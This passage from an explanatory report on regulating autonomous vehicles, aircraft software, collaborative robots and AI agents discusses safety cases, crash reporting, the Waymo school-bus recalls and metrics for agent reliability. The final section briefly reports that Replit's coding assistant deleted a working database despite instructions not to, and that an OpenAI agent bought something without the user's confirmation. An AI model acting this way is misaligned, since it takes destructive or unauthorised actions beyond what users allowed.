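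Much of China's national standard resembles the UN rules. China's representative told a UN working party in January that it was based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management and review its safety documents. Outside organisations then run confirmation tests on a track, on public roads and in simulation.

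The main difference is in the confirmation tests. The UN draft left such tests up to each country, whereas China bases them on national test standards, including the one with the traffic light test. Those standards were voluntary, but a mandatory scheme now uses them. The track standard also requires a bus to pull up at a stop in one attempt, with its step no more than 30 centimetres from the edge of the lane, and to start opening its doors within 3 seconds. The developers may not change the software during the tests.

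These figures show whether a vehicle can carry out particular manoeuvres, but none of them limits how often it may crash. China's tests therefore have no equivalent of the EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The tests for night and bad weather are in an annex that only offers guidance, although many systems will drive in the dark and the rain.

China may add another fixed test. A draft of its road traffic law, published in August 2026, would require each automated vehicle to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before the authorities allow its production or import. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that a mandatory standard setting out such a test went out for comment in September. China had also been moving towards checking documents. IGARR's *China* (2026) lists a check of the safety file among the March draft safety standard's additions to the voluntary standard of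 2024.

### How each form goes wrong

Developers can train a vehicle for a test they know in advance. The Chinese test of arrow-shaped traffic signals takes place at a junction with a 40 km/h limit and at least two lanes each way. A network could learn to handle that junction perfectly and still misread a faded arrow on a narrow street.

Fixed tests also go out of date. If researchers find a fault in a limit the UN forum has adopted, correcting it requires a proposal, a vote and another six months for objections. As far as public summaries show, UN Regulation 157 still includes the threshold driver model, which crashed in three situations where human drivers had not.

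A manufacturer can revise a safety case much faster, but must do so often. A document before the UN forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained AI system as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. The Alliance complains that so much documentation could slow updates that improve vehicles. That objection is reasonable for minor changes, but retraining the shuttle's detector would weaken the evidence from the 6,000 stopped vehicles.

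The bigger danger is that the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The type had received a safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to find the flaws behind the fire. Those responsible had assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service must be safe, and treated the work as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards open, but the safety case still gave people unjustified confidence in the aircraft.

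A good assessor would have noticed the open hazards, but good assessors are scarce. The Alliance claims that no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases as deeply as the UN rules envisage. It has an interest in lighter reviews, but an authority that has never approved a driverless car is unlikely to have many people who know how to challenge a safety case. The shortage matters more under the 1958 agreement because countries recognise each other's approvals, so a company could apply to the authority with the least demanding review.

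The Alliance wants to let a manufacturer's own staff act as independent reviewers if they work in a separate part of the company. They know the system well and can start at once, but they share an employer with the engineers they criticise. It would make sense to use them for a first check and have the authority appoint the final assessor. The authority could also ask that assessor to write the strongest argument that the vehicle is unsafe, which the manufacturer would have to answer.

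US lawsuits give companies another reason to hide doubts. The Alliance warns that lawyers could obtain safety cases in lawsuits and asks for limits on using internal safety analyses as admissions. If an engineer writes that the shuttle may miss trailers in low sun, and it later hits one, a lawyer could show that sentence to the jury. Without some protection, companies may record fewer such doubts. But complete protection would deny an injured person the evidence that a company knew about a danger and ignored it.

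Fixed tests have none of these problems with candour or bias. They are also fairer to small companies, because they make clear exactly what a company has to achieve. But a safety case is the better main requirement for a new kind of vehicle with many unforeseen ways to fail, because a fixed test can only find the failures that its designers expected.

### Mixed designs

Most regulators outside the United States now combine fixed tests with a safety case. The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles sets performance requirements, such as the cut-in formula, and also requires the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. China combines an audit and document review with confirmation tests. The combination works because each method can catch failures that the other misses. A car that runs a red light on the track fails however persuasive its safety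 case is, and the safety case must still show that a car trained for the track can handle conditions such as low sun.

If the authority reads the safety case before running its own tests, it can design them to check the claims it doubts. For the shuttle, it could place a low trailer on the track at sunset, and have a car cut in front of the shuttle and then swerve round a stationary vehicle. These few runs would be more informative than a hundred stops behind a clearly visible car.

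An authority can also make a fixed test harder to train for by publishing the ranges and keeping the exact values secret. It could randomly draw 60 of the 10,000 cut-ins in the earlier example. If the vehicle passes all 60, the authority can be 95% confident that the vehicle would fail fewer than 5% of the 10,000. Those failures could still include all the most dangerous cut-ins, so the authority should draw extra cut-ins from the difficult end of the range.

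This would probably fit US law as well. Some federal standards already require a vehicle to pass at any speed within a stated range, and the manufacturer doesn't know which speed NHTSA will choose. Each run would have a measurable result, so the test would remain objective. NHTSA could put tests of this kind in a safety standard and require the safety case under a separate regulation, as the Alliance suggests. It would then audit the safety case after the manufacturer had certified the vehicle, which is later than in Europe or China. The first passengers would therefore be relying on a safety case that nobody outside the company had checked.

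## Checking the metrics after approval

Outside reviewers can't confirm all of a safety case before launch, because much of it is prediction. The shuttle's developers assumed that vehicles would cut in six times an hour, and that fewer than one driver in 50 would then swerve late round a stopped vehicle. A reviewer can ask where those figures came from, but only traffic on the ring road can show whether they are right, and a new junction could make them wrong. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring after approval, and decide in advance which results call for action.

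### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the developers must treat the claim as doubtful and investigate.

Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its 1,000 robotaxis fail to stop at no more than one stop sign in a million. Each car passes 200 signs a day, so the fleet passes 6 million in 30 days and should miss at most 6 on average. Some months will be worse by chance. If the company sets an alarm at 11 misses a month, a fleet exactly at the claimed limit will trigger a false alarm about once every two years. A fleet that misses signs at twice the claimed limit has a 65% chance of triggering the alarm in any one month and an 88% chance of doing so within two months.

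In its first month the fleet misses 14 signs. The engineers find that leaves partly hid ten of them and that all the test images of stop signs were taken in winter, so they now know those images were inadequate evidence. They can route the cars away from the overgrown signs the same day and retrain the detector later.

The problem would have taken far longer to show up in crash records. If one missed sign in 500 leads to an injury crash, 14 misses a month produce one such crash about every three years.

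A car that doesn't detect a stop sign can't log the miss. The manufacturer has to find misses another way, for example by comparing each car's path with a map of known signs. The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles allows for this, because it defines in-service monitoring to include data from other sources as well as the manufacturer's own.

Regulators are still deciding what to require. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety performance indicators on the agenda of a UN working group that meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking that would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes".

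### What companies have to report

The United States has the most detailed public system. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. For vehicles with an ADS, it works like this:

| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| A crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag opens, or any vehicle needs a tow | Within 5 calendar days |
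| Another crash with expected damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month |
| A crash with less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month |
| A crash with less damage, if another vehicle hit the automated one | None |
| A near miss or traffic violation without a crash | None |

The order applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report a crash if the system handed control to a person just before impact. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if its only source is an unverified news story. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

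According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency expects about 5,400 reports a year on vehicles with an ADS, roughly half of them under the five-day rule. It publishes the reports every month, with some redactions. The order lapses three years after it was issued in April 2025, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

The EU's approach focuses less on individual crashes. Under the European Commission's regulation, manufacturers send approval authorities data showing how safely the system performs in service. This could include the stop-sign indicator, which the US order would leave out unless a missed sign led to a crash.

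The UN rules require monitoring, and the draft that governments considered early in 2026 defined "significant" and "critical" occurrences for this purpose, with thresholds in an annex. Manufacturers would report occurrences and also file periodic reports. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a draft of the accompanying guidance includes reporting templates and defines thresholds for critical occurrences.

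### How serious an event should be

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that two of the draft's triggers would cover trivial events. One was an injury that needs "medical attention", which could include an injury treated with a bandage at a pharmacy. The other was damage that requires a tow, which could include a light knock to a sensor, since that can leave an automated car unable to drive. The Alliance asked for thresholds that mirror those in the US order.

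That would solve only part of the problem. The US order's injury trigger is clearer because it depends on whether someone was taken to hospital. But the order also requires a report within five days when a crash involving an ADS leads to a tow, and a monthly report for crashes with much less damage.

There is also a good case for broad reporting triggers. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, citing incident reports, and Waymo later recalled software that could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* records no injuries in the collisions with these barriers. If companies had reported only injuries, NHTSA might not have learned of the fault until someone was hurt.

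Broad reporting also doesn't take much time. NHTSA estimates two hours per report, or about 160 hours a year for the average company with an ADS. Authorities can sort reports by severity, but they can't examine unreported events.

NHTSA has narrowed the range of events that trigger a report. It argues that reports of minor damage rarely help its investigations, and it rejected calls to include near misses because of the extra work. It still learns of other problems through complaints and news reports, but only if somebody notices them.

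### How crash reports can mislead

Reporters and researchers often use the published US crash reports to compare companies, but the reports are poorly suited to this because they omit the distance driven. A company with 60 crashes in 17 million miles looks ten times worse than one with 6 in half a million, although its rate per mile is less than a third as high. NHTSA declined to add mileage, explaining that its reporting order gives early warning of defects and isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That is a fair account of the order's purpose, but companies could supply fleet mileage in minutes, and it would make the warnings much easier to interpret.

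Companies are also more likely to learn of some crashes than others. NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year on cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises, and 5,400 on vehicles with an ADS, although far more cars have Level 2. This is partly because companies don't have to report minor Level 2 crashes. A robotaxi's sensors also record its collisions in detail, whereas a carmaker may never hear that a private owner's car knocked over a cyclist, particularly if no airbag deployed.

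Changes in the reporting rules can look like changes in safety. The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025. Suppose a fleet had 100 reportable crashes a month under the old rules, and 30 of them were light bumps from other cars. Its count would fall to 70 under the new rules even if its cars drove as before. Anyone plotting a trend across June 2025 should first remove the crashes that the new rules exclude.

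Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the written description of the crash. These are among the most useful details for judging a safety case. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether crashes increased after an update. In 2025, the crash descriptions in Tesla's robotaxi reports were redacted in the public data, while Waymo's were public. Researchers could therefore judge who had caused a Waymo crash, at least by Waymo's account, but they couldn't do this for Tesla's robotaxi crashes.

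That account may be incomplete. In the October 2023 case described earlier, Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, and in a 2024 consent order the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. NHTSA wants early warning, so it doesn't verify every report beforehand, but it compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints.

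### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove round the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on the basis of a media report, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists no reports from the manufacturer. No crash had occurred, so the Standing General Order didn't require Waymo to report the incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

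The school district in Austin, Texas, checked video from its bus cameras and found that Waymo cars had been passing its buses illegally since the first week of the school year. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers hadn't reported any of this. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place, and in one case a student was still in the road.

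In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its vehicles had illegally passed school buses. In the same statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), it said its vehicles had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure could be accurate despite the violations. Passing a school bus rarely ends in a collision, so even dozens of violations would hardly affect a crash rate measured over 100 million miles.

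The share of stopped school buses for which the car waited until the stop arm retracted would have shown the problem, because that metric has the right denominator. If Waymo's cars met 300 such buses a week in Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be one for every 200 buses. If the safety case had claimed one in 10,000, a single violation in the first week would have been reason to investigate, because the chance of seeing one at that rate was only 3%.

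The indicator would also need to cover the people who help the cars. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Retraining the car's software to recognise buses wouldn't prevent this mistake, so the company would also have to measure how often its assistants give wrong answers.

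Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. A company comparing its cars with local drivers might therefore have concluded that the cars were doing well, although the law requires everyone to stop.

On 9 November 2026, after the recall, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, in a review covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. The claim would be much more informative alongside the number of school buses the cars have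 met since March.

Other recalls in 2026 followed a similar pattern. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final fix. Assessing the risk to road workers requires knowing how many closures the cars encountered, even though 11 entries are few for such a large fleet.

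### An indicator for the Cruise crash

The Cruise crash was harder to anticipate by counting similar events, because a pedestrian is rarely trapped under a car. A count of the times the car moved after hitting someone whose position it had not detected would have stayed at zero until the crash. A more frequent event is the software losing track of a person within 2 metres of the car. Most of these cases would be harmless, such as when a passer-by bends down beside the bumper. But if the safety case included the claim that the software always detected whether somebody was next to the car, each case would be evidence against that claim.

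A rule can also specify what a vehicle must do after a collision. The UN draft required it to remain stationary unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A stopped car can be dangerous on a fast road, so the rule might allow it to move once a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is near it. The operator's confirmation would also need checking, as the case in Austin showed.

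### When a software update needs new approval

The school-bus recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. These dates suggest that an update introduced the fault, but schools in Austin also reopened in August. Few school buses were running over the summer, so a summer without violations would have shown little about the older software.

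US authorities don't approve updates, so they usually learn of a bad one from its effects. Type approval gives EU authorities more control. The European Commission's regulation provides for an identification number for software that affects a vehicle's approved characteristics, which helps an authority check whether a car still runs the approved software. Vehicles that differ in the essential design of their driving system count as different types.

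An authority can't re-examine everything whenever a company corrects a spelling mistake on a passenger screen. It makes more sense to ask which claims in the safety case the update could make false:

| Update | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| New layout for the passenger screen | The company records it |
| Longer following gap in traffic | The company repeats the affected tests and sends the authority the results |
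| Retrained pedestrian detector, or permission to drive in rain | The authority approves it before release |
| Urgent fix for a known danger | The company restricts the cars at once, and the authority approves the fix provisionally |

Urgent fixes are the hardest to handle. If cars are illegally passing stopped school buses, a six-month review would leave the fault in place, but a quick release could put a fix on the road without enough evidence that it works. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven school buses, and that two or three more violations followed. If the cars failed at one bus in 200 and the test included 100 encounters, they had a 61% chance of handling all of them correctly. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the failure rate was below one in 2,000 would take 6,000 encounters without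 a failure, or 20 weeks at 300 encounters a week. Provisional approval should therefore require the cars to avoid stopped school buses where possible, and should last only while the indicator stays below its threshold.

Small updates can also add up. If each monthly update raises the crash rate by 3%, comparing each version with the previous one is unlikely to reveal the increase, but after two years the rate has doubled. The company should also compare each new version with the last one the authority approved. If the combined changes would alter a claim in the safety case, the company should apply for approval again, even if every update was minor.

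## Applying the steps to aircraft, industrial robots and software agents

Airliner software changes far less often than a robotaxi's, so aviation authorities seldom have to judge monthly updates. They have also had decades to work out what to measure. Software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing code, are much newer, and there is no agreement yet on how reliable they must be. Industrial robots fall between the two. A robot that touches a person must keep the force within a set limit, which a technician can check by direct measurement.

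### Aircraft failures and their probability limits

Aviation authorities set a stricter limit for a failure the more harm it could do. For large aircraft, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, passenger discomfort | 10⁻³ |
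| Major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from a target for all the aircraft's systems together of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The EU's criterion for automated vehicles is also 10⁻⁷, but it covers deaths from driving as a whole, while the aviation target covers only accidents caused by the aircraft's systems.

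Manufacturers cannot fly a billion hours before approval, so they calculate the probability of a crash from the failure rates of components. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if a pump and its backup have both failed, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. A warning light comes on when the main pump fails, but the backup can fail unnoticed, so mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, there is a 1% chance that the backup has failed, so the average over the interval is 0.5%. The probability of a crash is 10⁻⁵ × 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is fifty times the limit. The manufacturer could meet the limit by having mechanics check the backup every 20 hours, or more sensibly by adding a second warning light. FAA rules require manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical.

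The calculation depends on accurate failure rates and on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. The FAA therefore also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is rare enough. It treats the limits as guidelines, so a result of 3 × 10⁻⁹ may still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. If pilots can recognise a warning and the response isn't too demanding, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would quickly counter an automatic system if it pushed the nose down by mistake. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. Congress later told the FAA to have manufacturers document pilot response times clearly, and the 2024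 guidance implements this requirement. The manufacturer of a pilotless aircraft would need another safeguard wherever the analysis now relies on the crew.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Software fails when it meets a situation that its developers got wrong, not from wear as a pump does. The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its possible states. Manufacturers instead use development assurance, a strict process designed to prevent and find mistakes. For software, the usual process is in DO-178C, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA.

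DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. The objectives include tracing code to requirements, and at level A someone other than the author must check much of the work.

The standard also specifies how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Suppose the panels on the wings that help an aircraft stop will rise if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed. These three conditions have eight combinations. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes only four:

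| Armed | Wheels spinning | Gear compressed | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the pilot has armed the panels, the first and third only in the state of the wheels, and the last two only in the state of the gear. With 20 conditions, developers would need at least 21 tests instead of about a million.

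These tests check the code against its requirements, which may themselves be wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in wind and rain. Its software would raise the spoilers on its wings only if both main landing gear legs bore weight or the wheels were spinning fast. One leg touched down late and the wheels slid on the water, so the spoilers rose about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died, although the software had met its requirements.

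Following DO-178C also doesn't establish a failure rate, and the standard warns against deriving one from its software levels. The best evidence that the process works is the long service record of software developed this way, but a developer using a new technique can't rely on that record.

### The risk ratio

A failure rate doesn't show how well a collision avoidance system prevents collisions. Engineers use the risk ratio for this:

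risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system ÷ near mid-air collisions without it

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. Engineers simulate the same encounters with and without the collision avoidance system. If 10,000 encounters lead to 500 near collisions without it and 60 with it, the risk ratio is 0.12, so the system removes 88% of the risk. Engineers should also report how many of the 60 the system caused, for instance by sending one aircraft up into another's path. If it caused 15, the other 45 were among the original 500, so it prevented 455.

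Drones have no pilot on board to look for other aircraft, so those that fly far from their operators may need a system that detects and avoids traffic. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which European authorities use, requires a risk ratio of at most 0.66 where the collision risk is low, 0.33 where it is medium and 0.1 where it is high. The requirement has to vary because the ratio doesn't measure how often near collisions happen. Suppose a drone without the system would have one near collision every 1,000 hours in busy airspace and one every 10,000 hours in quiet airspace. A ratio of 0.1 in the busy airspace and 0.66 in the quiet airspace would reduce these to one every 10,000 and about 15,000 hours, which are similar risks.

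The ratio also depends on which encounters engineers simulate. Suppose 90% of the near collisions in the simulation involve aircraft that broadcast their position, and the drone's ratio for them is 0.05. The other 10% involve gliders that broadcast nothing, and their ratio is 0.55. The overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1, so the drone meets the strictest limit even though glider pilots still face more than half their original risk. An authority should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of aircraft.

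### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Simulation can measure the risk ratio of a neural network as easily as that of ordinary code, but the evidence DO-178C requires is much harder to produce for a network. Test coverage reveals little about how thoroughly a network has been tested, because its code mainly multiplies and adds, and a single image can run nearly every line. Developers also can't trace a network's behaviour to requirements line by line, because the network learns that behaviour from data, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025).

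In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI in aviation by the role left to people. At level 0 the AI analyses information with no link to decisions, and at level 1 it assists a person. At level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. The levels do not measure how severe a failure would be, since even a system that only advises a pilot can be critical to safety.

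In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only outside the two highest assurance levels, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. This limit, which EASA planned to revisit with experience, excludes any network whose mistake could by itself crash the aircraft. A network that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot, one of the paper's examples, could qualify. EASA also asks applicants to set thresholds and evaluation periods for checking their design assumptions in service. These resemble the safety performance indicators described in the previous section.

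Binding rules are still some way off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Comments on that draft closed in August.

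The industry standard meant to fill the gap left by DO-178C is also late. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has worked on machine learning since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected in August of that year to publish the standard, called ED-324 or ARP6983, in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. The delay is tolerable for airliners, which can keep flying with pilots and conventional software, but makers of pilotless aircraft have no such fallback.

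Developers can already use AI more freely on the ground. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities says that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, engineers could use a language model to draft flight software if the draft then went through every step of DO-178C.

### Force and pressure limits for robots

Most industrial robots work behind fences, but some work beside people and may touch them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that Fisher and colleagues list as a supplement to the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, set limits for such contact. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated the specification. These are some of the 2016 limits for a body part that the robot presses against something:

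| Body part | Force | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 N/cm² at the breastbone |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 190 N/cm² for the weaker hand |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. If the contact lasts less than half a second and the person can move away, the limits double, except for the face and skull.

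The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the volunteers began to feel pain. The limit for each place is the 75th percentile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. The limits are therefore meant to prevent injury and severe pain, not all pain, and they may be too high for a child or a frail person.

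To measure the contact, a technician mounts a force sensor on a spring about as stiff as the relevant body part and places it in the robot's path. A soft pad imitates skin and muscle, and a pressure-sensitive film shows where the force is concentrated. The robot hits the sensor at working speed. The technician compares the readings from the first half second with the doubled limits and the later readings with the ordinary limits.

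Engineers can estimate a permissible speed beforehand by assuming that the spring absorbs all the energy of the collision:

½μv² = F² ÷ 2k, so v = F ÷ √(μk)

Here v is the robot's speed, F the force limit and k the stiffness of the body part. μ, the effective mass of the collision, is the product of the two moving masses divided by their sum. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms, μ is 600 ÷ 55, or 10.9 kilograms. With the doubled limit of 280 newtons, the robot may move at 0.54 metres per second.

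If the robot carries a bracket that would touch the chest over only half a square centimetre, the pressure limit matters more. The doubled limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre then permits only 120 newtons, and the permissible speed falls to 0.23 metres per second. A supplier therefore can't certify an arm as safe for every job, since a different gripper or part can more than halve the permissible speed.

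Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards barely address autonomy. The contact limits work without addressing it because they apply however the robot chose its movement. If a separate safety controller caps the speed and force, a factory can replace the program that plans the movements with a neural network and keep much of its evidence. But the limits cover only contact, so they don't protect someone if the robot drops a heavy part on their foot. A robot swinging a knife near a person is also unsafe at any reasonable speed.

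### Standard tests for response robots

Fire and bomb squads use robots in places too dangerous for people, and they need to know what a robot can do before buying one. NIST developed tests for this, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. In separate tests, robots cross gaps, climb stairs, drive over uneven blocks and search mazes, and operators read eye charts through the robots' cameras. Much of the apparatus is ordinary timber and plywood, so that laboratories and fire stations can build the same course.

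The operator usually works out of sight of the robot, as in a real emergency, and repeats each task many times. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would cross a 40-centimetre gap ten times in a row in 11% of tests, so ten crossings without a failure are fair evidence that a robot's true rate is higher. Thirty would be much stronger evidence, since a robot with an 80% rate would complete them all in only about one of every 800 sets of thirty.

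These standards define how to measure performance and let the buyer set the pass mark. One bomb squad may need a robot that climbs steep stairs, while another needs one small enough to drive under a car. This works because the buyer knows the job and bears the consequences of a poor choice. It would work less well for a robotaxi, because the pedestrians it endangers don't choose it. The tests also measure the robot and its operator together, so a robot that scores well with the manufacturer's best operator may do worse with a firefighter who uses it twice a year.

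### Why an average score says little about an agent

Developers usually report the share of tasks that a software agent completes in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. If an agent completes 95% of tasks and its failures are independent, it will complete ten in a row only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. To complete all ten 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each task.

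The average also conceals whether the failures are predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same average can therefore score very differently:

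| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results in five runs of each task | Five successes on 80 tasks, none on the other 20 | Four successes on each of 100 tasks |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A company could limit agent A to the 80 kinds of task it can do, but somebody would have to check agent B's result on every task. Consistency needs to be read alongside success, because an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1 for consistency.

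Averages also count all failures equally. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a working database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. On a benchmark, either could count as one failed task, the same as a wrongly formatted date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review from September 2026, likewise notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It therefore recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task. Checking only the final result would miss an agent that emailed a customer list to a stranger before booking the right flight.

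### Metrics for the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers a software agent's results, its sequence of actions and its costs. Robustness compares the agent's success under normal conditions with its success when tools fail, data formats change or users phrase the same request differently. If the agent completes 80% of tasks as first worded and 70% when they are reworded, its robustness to wording is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875.

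Predictability concerns whether an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help a user decide which tasks to check, so a separate metric measures whether its confidence is higher on the tasks it completes successfully than on those it fails.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The FAA's limits, by contrast, allow a minor failure a million times as often as a catastrophic one. Rabanser and colleagues recognise the danger of averaging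 and treat safety as a separate constraint, outside their overall score. An authority should also set a separate limit for each level of severity.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, one with 165 research tasks for a general assistant and the other with 26 airline customer service tasks. The agents attempted each task five times. Over that period, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research tasks, even though the models became much more accurate.

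Most agents handled failed tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The newest models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, and their serious violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the marking key. Removing these tasks made most agents look better calibrated, because the key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong. An authority that used the original benchmark would have counted some of the benchmark's errors as the agents' mistakes.

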